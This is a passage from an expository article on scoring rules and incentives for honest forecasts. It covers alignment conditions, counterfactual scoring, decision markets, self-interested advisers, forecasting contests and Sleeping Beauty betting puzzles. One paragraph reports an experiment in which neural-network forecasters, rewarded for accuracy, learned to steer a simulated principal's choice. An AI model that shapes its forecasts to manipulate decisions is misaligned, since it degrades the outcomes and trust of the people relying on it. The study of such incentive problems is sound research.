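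An organiser could avoid all this by keeping the question secret until the agent has acted. Pęski and Stewart doubt that this works in experiments that repeat the task, because subjects come to expect the question.

### The alignment condition

Pęski and Stewart ask which questions an organiser can pay for without changing the choice. Let u(a, θ) be the payoff of action a when the outcome is θ, and let X(a, θ) be the quantity whose expected value the agent has to report. The organiser needs a payment under which, for every possible belief, the honest report is the only best one and the best actions are the same as they would be without the question. Such a payment exists if the question is aligned with the payoff, which means that for every action and outcome

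X(a, θ) = γ(a) × [λ × u(a, θ) + d(θ)] + κ(a),

where λ is 0 or 1 and γ(a) is never zero. In words, the question must ask either what the action will pay (λ = 1) or about something the action does not affect (λ = 0). The organiser may add an amount d that depends only on the outcome, and may change the units and the zero point separately for each action.

The question "How much do you expect to earn?" passes, because X is then u. So does a question about regret, which is the payoff of the action that turns out best minus the payoff of the action taken. For regret, γ is −1 and d is minus the best payoff available under each outcome.

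Paying for honest answers to "How likely is it that you chose correctly?" leaves the agent's choice unchanged in some tasks but not in others. Suppose an agent has to pick the right number from 1 to 4. If only the right number earns a point, the probability of being right equals the expected payoff, so the question doesn't change the choice. It can change the choice if a number next to the right one earns half a point. For example, suppose the agent gives the numbers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 48%, 26% and 26%. Picking 2 has an expected payoff of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for picking 1, but 1 is more likely to be exactly right. If the organiser pays for the confidence report with the price list from the last section, the report is worth about 0.62 after picking 1 and 0.53 after picking 2, so the agent picks 1 for the higher total. Pęski and Stewart prove that no other payment for this question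 avoids every such distortion.

Even an aligned question needs a suitable payment rule. The agent choosing between A and B was asked an aligned question, about its expected payoff, but the quadratic rule distorted its choice. With the price list, the agent compares known chances of a prize with a chance equal to its action's actual payoff. An honest prediction of q is then worth (1 + q²)/2, counting the prize as 1 point, which is 0.625 for A and about 0.601 for B. Adding the expected payoffs gives totals of 1.125 for A and about 1.051 for B, so the agent chooses A.

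Healy's slides explain the difference between the two payments with a formula. The price list pays half the quadratic score plus half the square of the actual payoff. Higher variance in the payoff lowers the first part and raises the second by the same amount on average, so the expected payment depends only on the expected payoff.

The proof that some questions fail uses beliefs for which two actions, a and b, tie for best. The payment for the report must preserve the tie, because a small advantage for either action would change the choice of agents with nearby beliefs. With four or more possible outcomes, the belief can vary without breaking the tie or changing the honest answer after a. Over such a range, one action and one report stay optimal, so the agent's best expected payoff is linear in the belief. The payoff from b must equal this payoff, so it must be linear too. It would not be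 linear if the honest answer after b changed, so that answer must also stay the same. Linear algebra then shows that the question must be aligned on a and b.

The question must be aligned across all the actions at once if any two actions can tie in this way, there are at least four actions, and their payoffs are sufficiently independent. Other tasks allow somewhat more questions. The table gives examples from Pęski and Stewart.

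| Task | Question | Can the organiser pay for it without distortion? |
|---|---|---|
| Any | How much do you expect to earn? | Yes |
| Any | How much more would the best action in hindsight have earned? | Yes |
| One multiple-choice question with a fixed reward | How likely is it that you are right? | Yes |
| A test paid by the number of right answers | How much better did you do in the second half than in the first? | Yes, if the reward for the report is not too large |
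| The same test | How likely is it that your score reached a certain level? | No |
| Estimating a probability, paid by squared error | How likely is your estimate to be within a certain distance of the truth? | No |

Asking an agent for its chance of reaching a certain score can change its choice, because a higher chance of reaching that score may require a lower average score. In an artificial example from Pęski and Stewart, a test repeats one four-option question four times. An agent that gives four different answers is sure to get exactly one right, so it can report a 100% chance of scoring at least one. If it thinks one option is more likely than the others, it would get more right on average by choosing that option every time.

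These results assume that the organiser knows the agent's utility and observes both the action and the outcome, and that the action does not affect the outcome. A student who predicts whether she will pass a test seems to violate the last assumption, since she can fail on purpose. Pęski and Stewart solve this by defining the outcome as the list of correct answers, which she cannot influence, and treating passing as the joint result of that list and her own answers.

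### Asking about every action

An organiser who needs the answer to a question that fails can ask more questions. Chen and colleagues propose the counterfactual scoring rule, which works as follows for any quantity Y that depends on the action and the outcome.

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. For every action it could have chosen, including the one it did choose, it reports the value of Y it would expect from that action.
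3. Once the outcome is known, the organiser works out what Y would have been under each action and adds up the squared errors of all the reports.
4. The organiser subtracts this sum from the payoff of the chosen action and converts the result into a chance of winning a fixed prize.

If r₁, r₂ and so on are the reports for actions a₁, a₂ and so on, the score before conversion is

u(a, θ) − [Y(a₁, θ) − r₁]² − [Y(a₂, θ) − r₂]² − …

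The chosen action a appears only in the first term, so the agent cannot reduce the penalties by choosing something easier to predict. Each penalty is smallest, on average, when the report is honest.

In the example with A and B, the agent reports 0.5 for A and 0.45 for B. The expected penalty is 0.25 for the first report and zero for the second, whichever action it takes. With 1 point added to keep the scale used earlier, the expected total is 0.5 + 1 − 0.25 = 1.25 if it chooses A and 0.45 + 1 − 0.25 = 1.20 if it chooses B. The difference between the two actions is still 0.05, so the agent chooses A.

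The rule is more useful for questions that have no direct solution. Chen and colleagues consider a subject who chooses between a fixed payment per correct answer and a tournament, then states her probability of earning at least a certain amount. If she faces three very able opponents, the fixed payment will probably earn her more, but she can predict her tournament earnings almost perfectly because she expects to come last. Under the counterfactual rule, she states the probability for both payment schemes, so choosing the tournament no longer makes her predictions look better.

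This method requires one question per action. There are only two actions here, but in a test with ten four-option questions, each possible answer sheet is an action, and there are more than a million of them. If there are fewer outcomes than actions, the organiser can instead ask for the probability of each outcome and calculate everything else. The organiser can also group similar actions and ask one question per group, but this risks some distortion within a group.

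Sometimes a few answers determine all the others. Suppose the agent guesses a number and the organiser wants to know the expected squared distance between the guess a and the true number θ. Since (a − θ)² = a² − 2aθ + θ², the organiser can calculate this for every possible guess from the expected values of θ and θ². The agent can report those two values, neither of which depends on its guess. In general, the number of questions needed is at most the rank of the table that lists Y for each action and outcome. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row can be built by scaling and adding the others.

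Chen and colleagues generalise the alignment condition to a set of m questions, which they call joint alignment:

X(a, θ) = Γ(a) × [λ × u(a, θ) + d(θ)] + κ(a).

X, λ, d and κ are now lists of m numbers, and Γ(a) is an invertible m-by-m matrix. Each question may therefore be a blend of m simpler questions that would pass individually, as long as the organiser can recover the answers to the simpler questions from the answers to the blended ones. Joint alignment is always sufficient. Under some technical conditions, it is also necessary if the organiser wants to be able to adapt the questions to an agent that interprets them with a slight bias.

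The counterfactual rule also requires the organiser to find out what would have happened under the actions the agent did not take. If A is a bet on a coin, someone has to toss the coin even when the agent chooses B. This is easy in a laboratory but often impossible elsewhere. When a doctor treats a patient, nobody can observe how that patient would have done without treatment, so nobody can score the doctor's prediction of that outcome.

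## Proofs about forecasts that decide what is done or who wins

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting optimal for an agent whose report affects only its own payment. But many reports have other effects. A forecast may lead a company to pick a project or depositors to empty a bank, and a contest may give its only prize to whoever scores best. In such cases, an agent can gain by lying under a proper scoring rule, even if it is risk-neutral and cares only about the payment.

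### A forecast that selects the option

Suppose a principal, the person who has to decide, can take option A or option B. An adviser believes that A would succeed with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. The adviser reports a probability of success for each, and the principal takes the option with the higher reported probability. Once the outcome is known, the adviser scores 1 point minus the squared error of the forecast for that option.

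If the adviser is honest, the principal takes A. The expected squared error of an honest forecast p is p(1 − p), so the adviser expects 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76 points. If the adviser instead calls A hopeless and reports 0.1 for B, the principal takes B and the adviser expects 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 points. The principal's chance of success falls from 60% to 10%. Checking the forecast against the result will not expose the lie, because the false forecast was about A, which the principal never tried.

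The adviser prefers B only because B's failure is easier to predict than A's success. The expected score for an honest forecast is lowest at 50% and rises towards 0% and 100%, so the adviser steers the principal to the option whose probability of success is furthest from 50%. If A had a 95% chance of success, an honest forecast would have an expected score of about 0.95 and the adviser would have no reason to lie. The agent in the last section chose its own action, so it could drift towards predictable results and still report honestly, but here the principal chooses, so the adviser has to lie to get the predictable result.

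### The impossibility result

In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can make complete honesty the only best report if the report determines the principal's choice with certainty. Chen and Kash extended the result to many other ways of choosing in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011). The example shows why. An adviser who reports 0.6 for A can report anything below 0.6 for B, and the principal will still take A and pay only for the forecast about A.

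The principal might settle for an adviser who forecasts the chosen option honestly and gains nothing by lying about the others. Even this is impossible with a symmetric scoring rule, which treats success and failure alike, as Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Under such a rule, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected score, and it is higher than the score for 50% because the curve of expected scores is convex. An adviser comparing a 50% option with a 10% option will therefore talk the principal out of the 50% option, which is the better one.

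Othman and Sandholm did find an asymmetric rule that works. It pays 2q − q² if the option succeeds and −q² if it fails, where q is the forecast for the option taken. This is the ticket scheme from earlier with the payments doubled. An honest forecast of p earns p² on average, which is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B, so the adviser wants the principal to take A. The quadratic rule is the same except that it adds 1 point when the event doesn't happen. The extra point did no harm when the agent could not affect the event, but here it rewards the adviser for steering the principal towards failure. To use the asymmetric rule, the principal has to say in advance which outcomes are good.

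### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999 to consult many experts. The market shows a forecast for each option, and traders take turns revising the forecasts. The principal acts on the final forecasts. For the option taken, each trader earns their own score minus the previous trader's score. The organiser cancels bets on the other options.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is 1/3. If she corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she did not improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company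 chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for her correction.

Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule does not solve this problem. Suppose the market's forecasts for two options are 0.80 and 0.30, while a trader believes 0.80 and 0.75. Correcting the second forecast to 0.75 earns her nothing, because the principal still takes the first option. If she reports 0.81 for the second, the principal takes it instead. Her expected payment is then the reduction in squared distance from her belief, 0.45² − 0.06², or about 0.20 points. As Chen and Kash note, a later trader with the same beliefs gains nothing by correcting the 0.81, so the forecast can stay there.

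They suggest paying a trader for her own score without deducting her predecessor's. This restores the incentives of a single adviser but costs more. In an ordinary market the deductions cancel out, so the organiser pays only the difference between the final score and the initial one. With separate payments, the total cost grows with the number of traders paid this way. The organiser could limit this cost by making the offer to one randomly chosen trader a day.

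### Choosing at random

Chen and Kash showed that strict honesty is possible if the principal gives every option some chance of being chosen. In the simplest version, the principal picks an option at random, with probabilities that may depend on the report, and divides the adviser's score by the probability of the chosen option.

Suppose the principal takes the option with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The adviser's expected payment is

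0.9 × (score on A)/0.9 + 0.1 × (score on B)/0.1 = score on A + score on B.

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser cannot gain by changing them. The adviser's average score is the same as if the principal could try both options and score both forecasts. An honest adviser earns an average of 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67 points. An adviser who calls A hopeless now earns 0.40 + 0.91 = 1.31, because the false forecast counts at full weight on average.

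The principal must divide the score as well as randomise. If the principal awarded the undivided score, an honest report would earn 0.775 points and a report calling A hopeless would earn 0.859. Chen, Kash and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will neglect questions she is unlikely to mark, unless those questions count for correspondingly more when she does mark them.

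This remedy requires the principal to sometimes take the worse option. Taking B 10% of the time lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55%. Reducing B's probability to 1% makes the loss smaller but raises the highest possible payment for a forecast about B from 10 points to 100. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that would pass the organiser's financial risk to a third party. But insurance does not help with an option that is too harmful to take even once. Hudson doubts that human decision makers can commit to such options, or even know the exact probability they give to each one.

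### Offsetting the adviser's own stake

An adviser may also care about the decision itself. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is too likely. The weather forecaster gets a kickback if she rents the hall.

Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is at least 40%, and the kickback is worth 0.2 points to the forecaster. The forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%, and the mayor pays him by the quadratic rule. Raising his report to 40% lowers his expected score by 0.1² = 0.01 points but earns him the kickback of 0.2, so he lies.

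If the mayor knows about the kickback, she can subtract 0.2 points from his payment whenever she rents the hall. The decision then makes no difference to his total, and honesty is optimal again. Boutilier proved that every payment that keeps such an adviser honest is a proper score minus the adviser's stake in the decision taken. The mayor need not reveal her threshold beforehand, as long as she promises to make the right deduction.

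She could also leave the kickback in place and give him an extra 0.2 points whenever she chooses the park. His incentives are the same, but the points now come from her. She may need to do this if he is free to refuse, because an adviser whose score is worth less than his stake might prefer to say nothing and hope for the decision he likes. To rule out silence regardless of what he expects, the principal may have to offer as much as the largest difference her decision could make to him. Boutilier therefore recommends advisers who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are close to the principal's.

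The deduction must also be accurate. If the mayor subtracts 0.19 points when the kickback is worth 0.20, the forecaster still gains 0.01 from a rental, which is enough to make him exaggerate if his belief is less than ten percentage points below her threshold. The damage is limited, because he gains from lying only when his belief is near the threshold, where the two decisions have similar value to her.

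Another approach is to outbid the stake. If the mayor multiplies the score by 20, a ten-point lie costs the forecaster 0.2 points, as much as the kickback is worth. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, gives a general condition under which advice stays honest:

γ > D + 2Lε.

Here γ is what the adviser loses by lying if someone else determines the result used for scoring, D is the adviser's stake in the decision, ε is how much the adviser's report can influence that result, and L is how strongly the payment depends on that result. Scaling up all payments raises γ and L by the same factor but leaves D unchanged. Larger payments can therefore overcome the adviser's stake in the decision but not the adviser's influence over the result, as when a contractor's own progress report helps determine whether the project counts as a success.

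Boutilier's rule does not make predictable options less attractive. In his model, the decision does not affect the event, so where the mayor holds her ceremony does not change whether it rains. If it did, she would also need another remedy.

### Paying the adviser in shares

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a principal who asks an adviser for a recommendation and a forecast of its results, then always follows the recommendation. They prove that any payment rule that never rewards a bad recommendation amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project, which pay in proportion to how well the project turns out for the principal.

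Suppose each share pays 1 point if the project succeeds, and the principal sells shares at gradually rising prices. This is the ticket scheme, except that the adviser also chooses which option the ticket is on. An adviser who buys until the price reaches the option's chance of success expects a profit of 0.18 points on A and 0.005 on B. The adviser therefore recommends A, the better option, and the number of shares bought shows its expected value.

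Such payments cannot strictly reward honesty about anything except the recommended option's expected value. Suppose one project is certain to earn 5 and another is equally likely to earn 0 or 10. The principal values them equally, so the adviser's best expected payment must be the same for both. Otherwise, the adviser would recommend the project that paid the adviser more even when it was slightly worse for the principal. The best expected payment must also be the same for any probability mixture of the two projects' results, so a report that is best for a mixture giving weight to both is equally good for either project alone and for every other mixture. The adviser therefore has a reason to reveal the average of 5 but no strict reason to reveal the risk.

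*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a way around this limit when the principal knows that the expected values of any two options differ by at least some minimum. The principal can then add a strictly proper score whose size stays below that minimum. In the example with A and B, the gap is 0.5. Giving the adviser 1 point for success plus 0.4 times the quadratic score yields an expected total of about 0.90 for recommending A and 0.46 for B, and also rewards a precise forecast.

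A principal who pays an adviser in shares gives up part of the proceeds. In the example, the adviser's expected profit is 30% of A's expected value. The principal can offer fewer shares, but this weakens the incentive. The principal must also be able to put a number on how good each outcome is, which may be harder than choosing between two clear forecasts. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when there are several advisers, nobody should be able to sell shares short, since an adviser who profits from failure has a reason to recommend a bad project.

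### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A public forecast can change the event it predicts even when no principal is choosing from a list. Researchers call this performative prediction. Hudson mentions inflation forecasts, which affect what consumers do and therefore inflation itself.

Suppose the chance of a bank run is 40 percentage points plus half the chance a forecaster announces. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 80%, since 40 + 80/2 = 80. Its expected score under the quadratic rule is 0.84. Announcing 100% raises the actual chance to 90% and the expected score to 0.90. The forecaster therefore scores higher by announcing an inaccurate chance that makes the run more likely.

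One possible solution is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. For example, a regulator could ask how likely a bank run would be if it guaranteed all deposits, and how likely if it did not. The forecasts can then affect the outcome only through the regulator's response. But the regulator will choose that response after reading the forecasts, which brings back the problem with options A and B.

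### Scoring two advisers against each other

Hudson's remedy lets the principal choose without randomising and without giving a value to every outcome. At least two advisers forecast the results of each option, and the principal takes the option with the most favourable forecast from any of them. With two advisers, each is paid their own score on the option taken minus the other's, so one adviser's gain is always the other's loss.

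Suppose both advisers know that the chances of success are 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B. If both are honest, the principal takes A and each earns 0. If one forecasts 0 for A, the principal still takes A because of the other's forecast of 0.6. The liar's expected score is then 0.40 against the honest adviser's 0.76, so the liar earns −0.36 on average. If both forecast 0 for A, the principal takes B and each still earns 0, but either could gain 0.36 on average by telling the truth about A. An easily predicted option raises both scores equally, so neither adviser gains by steering the principal towards it.

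An equilibrium is a set of reports from which no adviser can gain by deviating alone. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, the principal takes the best option and all the advisers forecast it honestly. The advisers have no incentive to lie about the other options, but they don't always have a strict incentive to tell the truth about them. Hudson also proved that no symmetric scoring rule without this zero-sum structure achieves the same result.

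The theorem depends on the assumption that all the advisers know the true probabilities. Suppose the true chances are 0.60 for A and 0.55 for B, but one adviser wrongly believes that B's chance is only 0.10. If the better-informed adviser is honest, the principal takes A and both advisers earn 0 points. If she reports 0.61 for B, the principal takes B, and she expects to earn about 0.20 points from her rival's error. Othman and Sandholm found this manipulation in decision markets.

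The advisers must also care only about their scores, and the principal must stick to the announced rule even when the forecasts conflict. In practice, the principal may find it hard to always believe the more optimistic adviser. With two advisers, a principal who maximises expected value can average their forecasts instead. The principal has to find and pay a second expert who is as well informed as the first. Since each adviser expects to earn 0 from the scores, the principal will probably have to add a fixed fee to get them to take part.

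Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated principal. The training deliberately allowed the networks to learn how their forecasts affected the principal's choice. Networks rewarded for accuracy alone learned to steer that choice. Their forecasts for all actions taken together became less accurate, and the principal's payoff stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and payoff both kept improving. Each network competed against a version of itself, so the experiment gives little evidence about rivals with very different information.

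All of these schemes assume that the principal knows which outcomes to ask about. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives an example in which a company can keep its old software or install an update. If the forecast separates minor from major failures, the old software has the higher expected value, 7.9 compared with about 7.4 for the update. If the forecast groups all failures together and the company treats the two kinds as equally likely, the update appears better, with 7.75 compared with 7.4 for the old software.

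They proved that no payment to a single adviser can always strictly reward the simplest list of outcomes that contains everything relevant. The shortest possible list is sometimes the right one, so it must earn the top payment, but then the adviser can earn that payment by submitting it every time. Adding a second adviser solves this problem. The first proposes a list, and the second may split its categories further. If the split changes the principal's decision, the second adviser gains at the first one's expense. The first therefore leaves out only details that would not affect the decision.

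### Contests with one prize

Forecasting contests often give a prize only to the person with the best score. Suppose your only rival reports a 70% chance of an event, and you also believe 70%. If you report 70%, you tie and win half the time. If you report 71%, you beat your rival whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time.

You would also win 70% of the time by reporting 100%. If you think the event is more likely than not and your rival's report does not change your mind, 100% is a best report whatever your rival says. When the event happens, you beat any lower report and tie with a rival who also said 100%. A contest on a single event can therefore reveal no more about your belief than paying you for the right yes-or-no answer would. The incentive to exaggerate is particularly strong if you expect your rival to report a more extreme probability than you believe. Witkowski, Freeman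 and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, consider someone who believes 80% and faces a rival who reports 90%. An honest report wins only 20% of the time, while any report above 90% wins 80% of the time.

No contest can strictly reward honesty if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. With one event and a given report from the rival, any report you make has one of only four results: you win whether or not the event happens, you lose either way, you win only if it happens, or you win only if it does not. There are infinitely many possible beliefs to report, so many different reports must have the same result and be equally good.

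Their solution is to draw the winner in a lottery. Each of n forecasters receives a score R between 0 and 1 from a strictly proper rule, such as the quadratic one, and wins the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

These probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. A forecaster cannot change the others' scores, so maximising the chance of winning means maximising the expected value of their own proper score. This holds even if they think their rivals know more than they do. Because there is only one prize, it also holds for a risk-averse forecaster, as with the binarized scoring rule.

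In the example with one rival, matching your rival's report of 70% still gives you a 50% chance of winning. Reporting 100% lowers that chance to 45.5% and your expected score from 0.79 to 0.70. The organiser must subtract the others' average score, because dividing each score by the total of all the scores instead would make the divisor depend on the outcome, and forecasters could again gain by misreporting.

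The contest encourages honest reports, but it often gives the prize to someone other than the most accurate forecaster. With n entrants, even a perfect forecaster wins with probability at most 2/n, which is 2% when there are 100 entrants. The incentive to be honest is also very weak. With 100 entrants, misreporting by ten percentage points lowers the chance of winning by one in 10,000, which reduces expected winnings by $1 if the prize is $10,000. No honest contest can do much better on a single event. Witkowski and colleagues proved that, for two forecasters, no other strictly honest contest is more likely to select the more accurate one, among contests that respond smoothly to reports, treat the entrants alike and always favour the more accurate.

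With many events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but it can do so slowly. If one of two forecasters has an average score 0.02 higher than the other, she wins each lottery about 51% of the time, which gives her roughly a 74% chance of the prize after 1,001 events and 98% after 10,001. The forecasters must also believe the events are independent, so that learning about one would not change their beliefs about another. This is doubtful for questions about the same election, for example.

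## Thought experiments in which the best bet does not match the belief

The proofs above assume that the highest price a risk-neutral agent will pay for a 1-point ticket on an event equals the agent's belief. Some philosophers have even defined the belief as that price. Risk aversion can make the two differ. Philosophers have found other causes by inventing cases, many of them strange, in which an agent seems to have good reason to bet at odds that differ from its belief.

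### The betting account of belief

Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting interpretation and the problem of interference*, describe the betting account of belief, which comes from Ramsey and de Finetti. A bet is fair for an agent who is willing to take either side of it. If an agent would buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, its betting rate for rain is 30%. On this account, that rate is the agent's degree of belief that it will rain.

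The account makes beliefs observable and gives a reason why they should obey the laws of probability. An agent that gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. It would spend $1.20 and collect $1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets a Dutch book if the agent would accept each bet but is certain to lose money on them together.

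Critics object that someone can have a belief without any disposition to bet. They imagine a monk so detached that he prefers no outcome to any other. He has no reason to accept or refuse any bet, yet he may still think rain is more likely than snow.

Betting on an event can also affect whether it happens. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013) treat this as the central difficulty in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*. Suppose a man who dislikes gambling is 95% sure that he will make no bets today. He should not pay even a cent for a ticket that wins if he makes none, because buying it would make him lose. A betting rate depends on how likely the event would be if the agent bet on it, which can differ from how likely the agent thinks it is.

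In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey dropped the psychological reading of probability in his earlier essay and instead treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. Some critics prefer to treat degree of belief as a basic, undefined concept that helps to explain choices but does not reduce to them.

A weaker link between belief and betting may be enough for most purposes. Bradley and Leitgeb's argument in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* (2006) requires only the norm that, other things being equal, an agent who is 50% confident in a proposition may accept a bet on it that pays at least twice the stake. The remaining dispute is over which other things must be equal.

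### Sleeping Beauty

The most famous test case is Sleeping Beauty, which the philosopher Adam Elga made widely known in 2000. On Sunday, researchers tell Beauty that they will put her to sleep, toss a fair coin, wake her on Monday and then put her back to sleep. They will wake her again on Tuesday only if the coin lands tails, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. When Beauty wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. How strongly should she believe that the coin landed heads?

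Halfers answer 1/2, because she knew in advance that she would wake up and has learned nothing relevant to the coin. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

Now suppose someone offers Beauty a ticket at every awakening. It costs c points and pays 1 point if the coin landed heads. If she always buys, she gains 1 − c after heads and loses 2c after tails, since she buys two losing tickets. Her expected total is

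(1 − c)/2 − c,

which is zero at c = 1/3. This calculation uses only the fair coin and the number of tickets, so halfers and thirders can both accept it on Sunday. A halfer who wakes up and pays no more than 1/3 need not have changed her mind about the coin. She may simply be allowing for the second ticket that she would buy after tails.

Paying Beauty for a stated probability leads to the same problem. If the organiser subtracts the squared error of her report q at every awakening, her expected total penalty is (1 − q)²/2 + q², which is lowest at q = 1/3. If the organiser scores only one report per experiment, the expected penalty is (1 − q)²/2 + q²/2, which is lowest at q = 1/2. The quadratic rule is strictly proper for a single report, but Beauty's best report still depends on how often the organiser applies the rule.

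Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, argued from bets like these that Beauty's belief should be 1/3. His bookie sleeps and wakes on the same schedule as Beauty, so he knows nothing that she does not. In Bradley and Leitgeb's version, she takes an even £15 bet on tails on Sunday. If she bets according to a belief of 1/2, she also takes an even £10 bet on heads at each awakening, and she loses overall whichever way the coin lands.

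| Coin | Sunday bet | Monday bet | Tuesday bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −£15 | +£10 | None | −£5 |
| Tails | +£15 | −£10 | −£10 | −£5 |

*Reflections on Sleeping Beauty* (Arntzenius 2002) had already pointed out that whether a halfer would take the waking bets depends on her decision theory. Causal decision theory values an action by what it causes, while evidential decision theory values it by what the agent should expect on learning that she has taken it. Beauty's situation is the same at both awakenings, so buying a ticket now is strong evidence that she also buys one on the other day, but it does not cause the other purchase. The table shows the highest price that each kind of Beauty would pay for the 1-point ticket.

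| Belief in heads | Decision theory | Expected value of buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Causal | (1/2)(1 − c) − (1/2)c | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | Evidential | (1/2)(1 − c) − (1/2)(2c) | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | Causal | (1/3)(1 − c) − (2/3)c | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | Evidential | (1/3)(1 − c) − (2/3)(2c) | 1/5 |

An observer who sees Beauty stop buying at 1/3 therefore cannot tell an evidential halfer from a causal thirder. Neither falls for a Dutch book, but the causal halfer falls for Hitchcock's and the evidential thirder falls for a different one. On Sunday, the evidential thirder bets £5 on heads at even odds. At each awakening, she sells a ticket that pays £8 on heads. She sells it for £2, which is above her break-even price of £1.60. After heads she wins £5 on the bet and loses £6 on the ticket, and after tails she loses £5 on the bet and receives £4 for the two tickets, so she is £1 down either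 way. Dutch books of this kind test a belief and a decision theory together, so anyone who wants to use one to settle Beauty's belief has to defend the decision theory first.

Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, denies that Beauty's betting odds differ from her belief. He compares her with two people who each decide whether to open a box. If both open, together they have an even chance of gaining $60 or losing $80, for an average loss of $10. If neither does, they lose nothing. Yet each does better by opening, whatever the other does. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and for a causal decision theorist it remains one even if the other person is her clone. Beauty faces the same total gains and losses if she pays $40 at every awakening for a ticket worth $100 on heads. A causal halfer can thus say that her bets match her belief, and that her losses come from a Prisoner's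 Dilemma between her Monday self and her Tuesday self.

Thirders can also hold that Beauty's bets match her belief, since on their view she bets at 1/3 because she believes 1/3. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, had doubts about Hitchcock's argument but gave another for the same conclusion. It works against halfers who follow the philosopher David Lewis in giving 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two tails awakenings. If the researchers then tell Beauty that it is Monday, she rules out one of the tails awakenings, and her belief in heads rises to 2/3. At that belief, a bet that wins £10 on heads and loses £20 on tails looks fair. Combined with Sunday's even bet of £15 on tails, it loses her £5 either way. She makes each bet exactly once, so the loss doesn't come from repeating a bet. The argument doesn't work against halfers who stay at 1/2 on hearing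 that it is Monday.

Philosophers still disagree about what Beauty should believe. In *Bayesian Beauty*, Milano gives a standard Bayesian model in which the answer 1/3 breaks none of the usual rules, which would explain why thirders can avoid Dutch books. Zhang (2026) defends 1/2 in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, both for an ordinary coin and for a quantum coin whose results both occur, in different branches of the world. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) argues against 1/2 by supposing that Beauty dreams. While dreaming, she gives heads a probability of 1/2, but on waking she learns that the researchers have woken her today, which makes heads less likely.

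### Bets whose size depends on the outcome

Bradley and Leitgeb looked for cases in which nobody would dispute the belief. In one, called Forgery, a bookie tosses a fair coin and then offers you an even bet on heads. If the coin landed heads, a trickster has replaced your notes and the bookie's with perfect but worthless copies. Otherwise, the money is real. You know this but cannot tell real notes from fake ones, so the offer gives you no information about the coin. Your belief in heads should stay at 50%, yet you should refuse the bet at any odds, because you can lose real money but win only fake money.

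Their second case, Hallucination, is closer to Sleeping Beauty. After tails, you receive two real offers of an even bet on heads, one after the other. After heads, you receive one real offer and hallucinate the other, in an unknown order. You have the same experiences either way, so your belief in heads stays at 50%. Any given offer is equally likely to be the first bet after tails, the second bet after tails, the real bet after heads or the hallucinated one. With a stake of s, the expected value of accepting is

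(1/4)(−s) + (1/4)(−s) + (1/4)(s) + (1/4)(0) = −s/4.

You should therefore refuse, although you think the coin is as likely to have landed heads as tails. Bradley and Leitgeb conclude that Beauty, too, can believe the probability of heads is 1/2 and bet as if she believed it was 1/3.

Hallucination differs from Beauty's case because any single offer may be unreal, so even someone who ignores the other offer should refuse. Beauty's offers are all real. With Lewis's probabilities, one even bet on heads is worth s/2 − s/4 − s/4 = 0 to her, and she has a reason to refuse it only if she considers her choice on the other day. Hallucination therefore shows that the best bet can differ from a belief, but not that it does in Beauty's case.

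The best bet can differ from the belief even without amnesia or illusions. In Bovens and Rabinowicz's "The Puzzle of the Hats", three players are each randomly given a white or black hat. Each sees only the other two hats, and the three share all gains and losses. A bookie offers to buy a single ticket from the group for $2, and the group must pay him $4 if the hats are not all the same colour. A player who sees two matching hats believes there is a 50% chance that her own is different, so $2 seems a fair price. But if every player who sees two matching hats agrees to sell, the group always sells. The hats differ in colour three times out of four, so the group receives $2 and pays out $3 on average. The player should therefore ask for $3. When all three hats match, her agreement makes no difference because the other two players would sell anyway. When the hats differ, the group sells only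 if she agrees, and it loses money.

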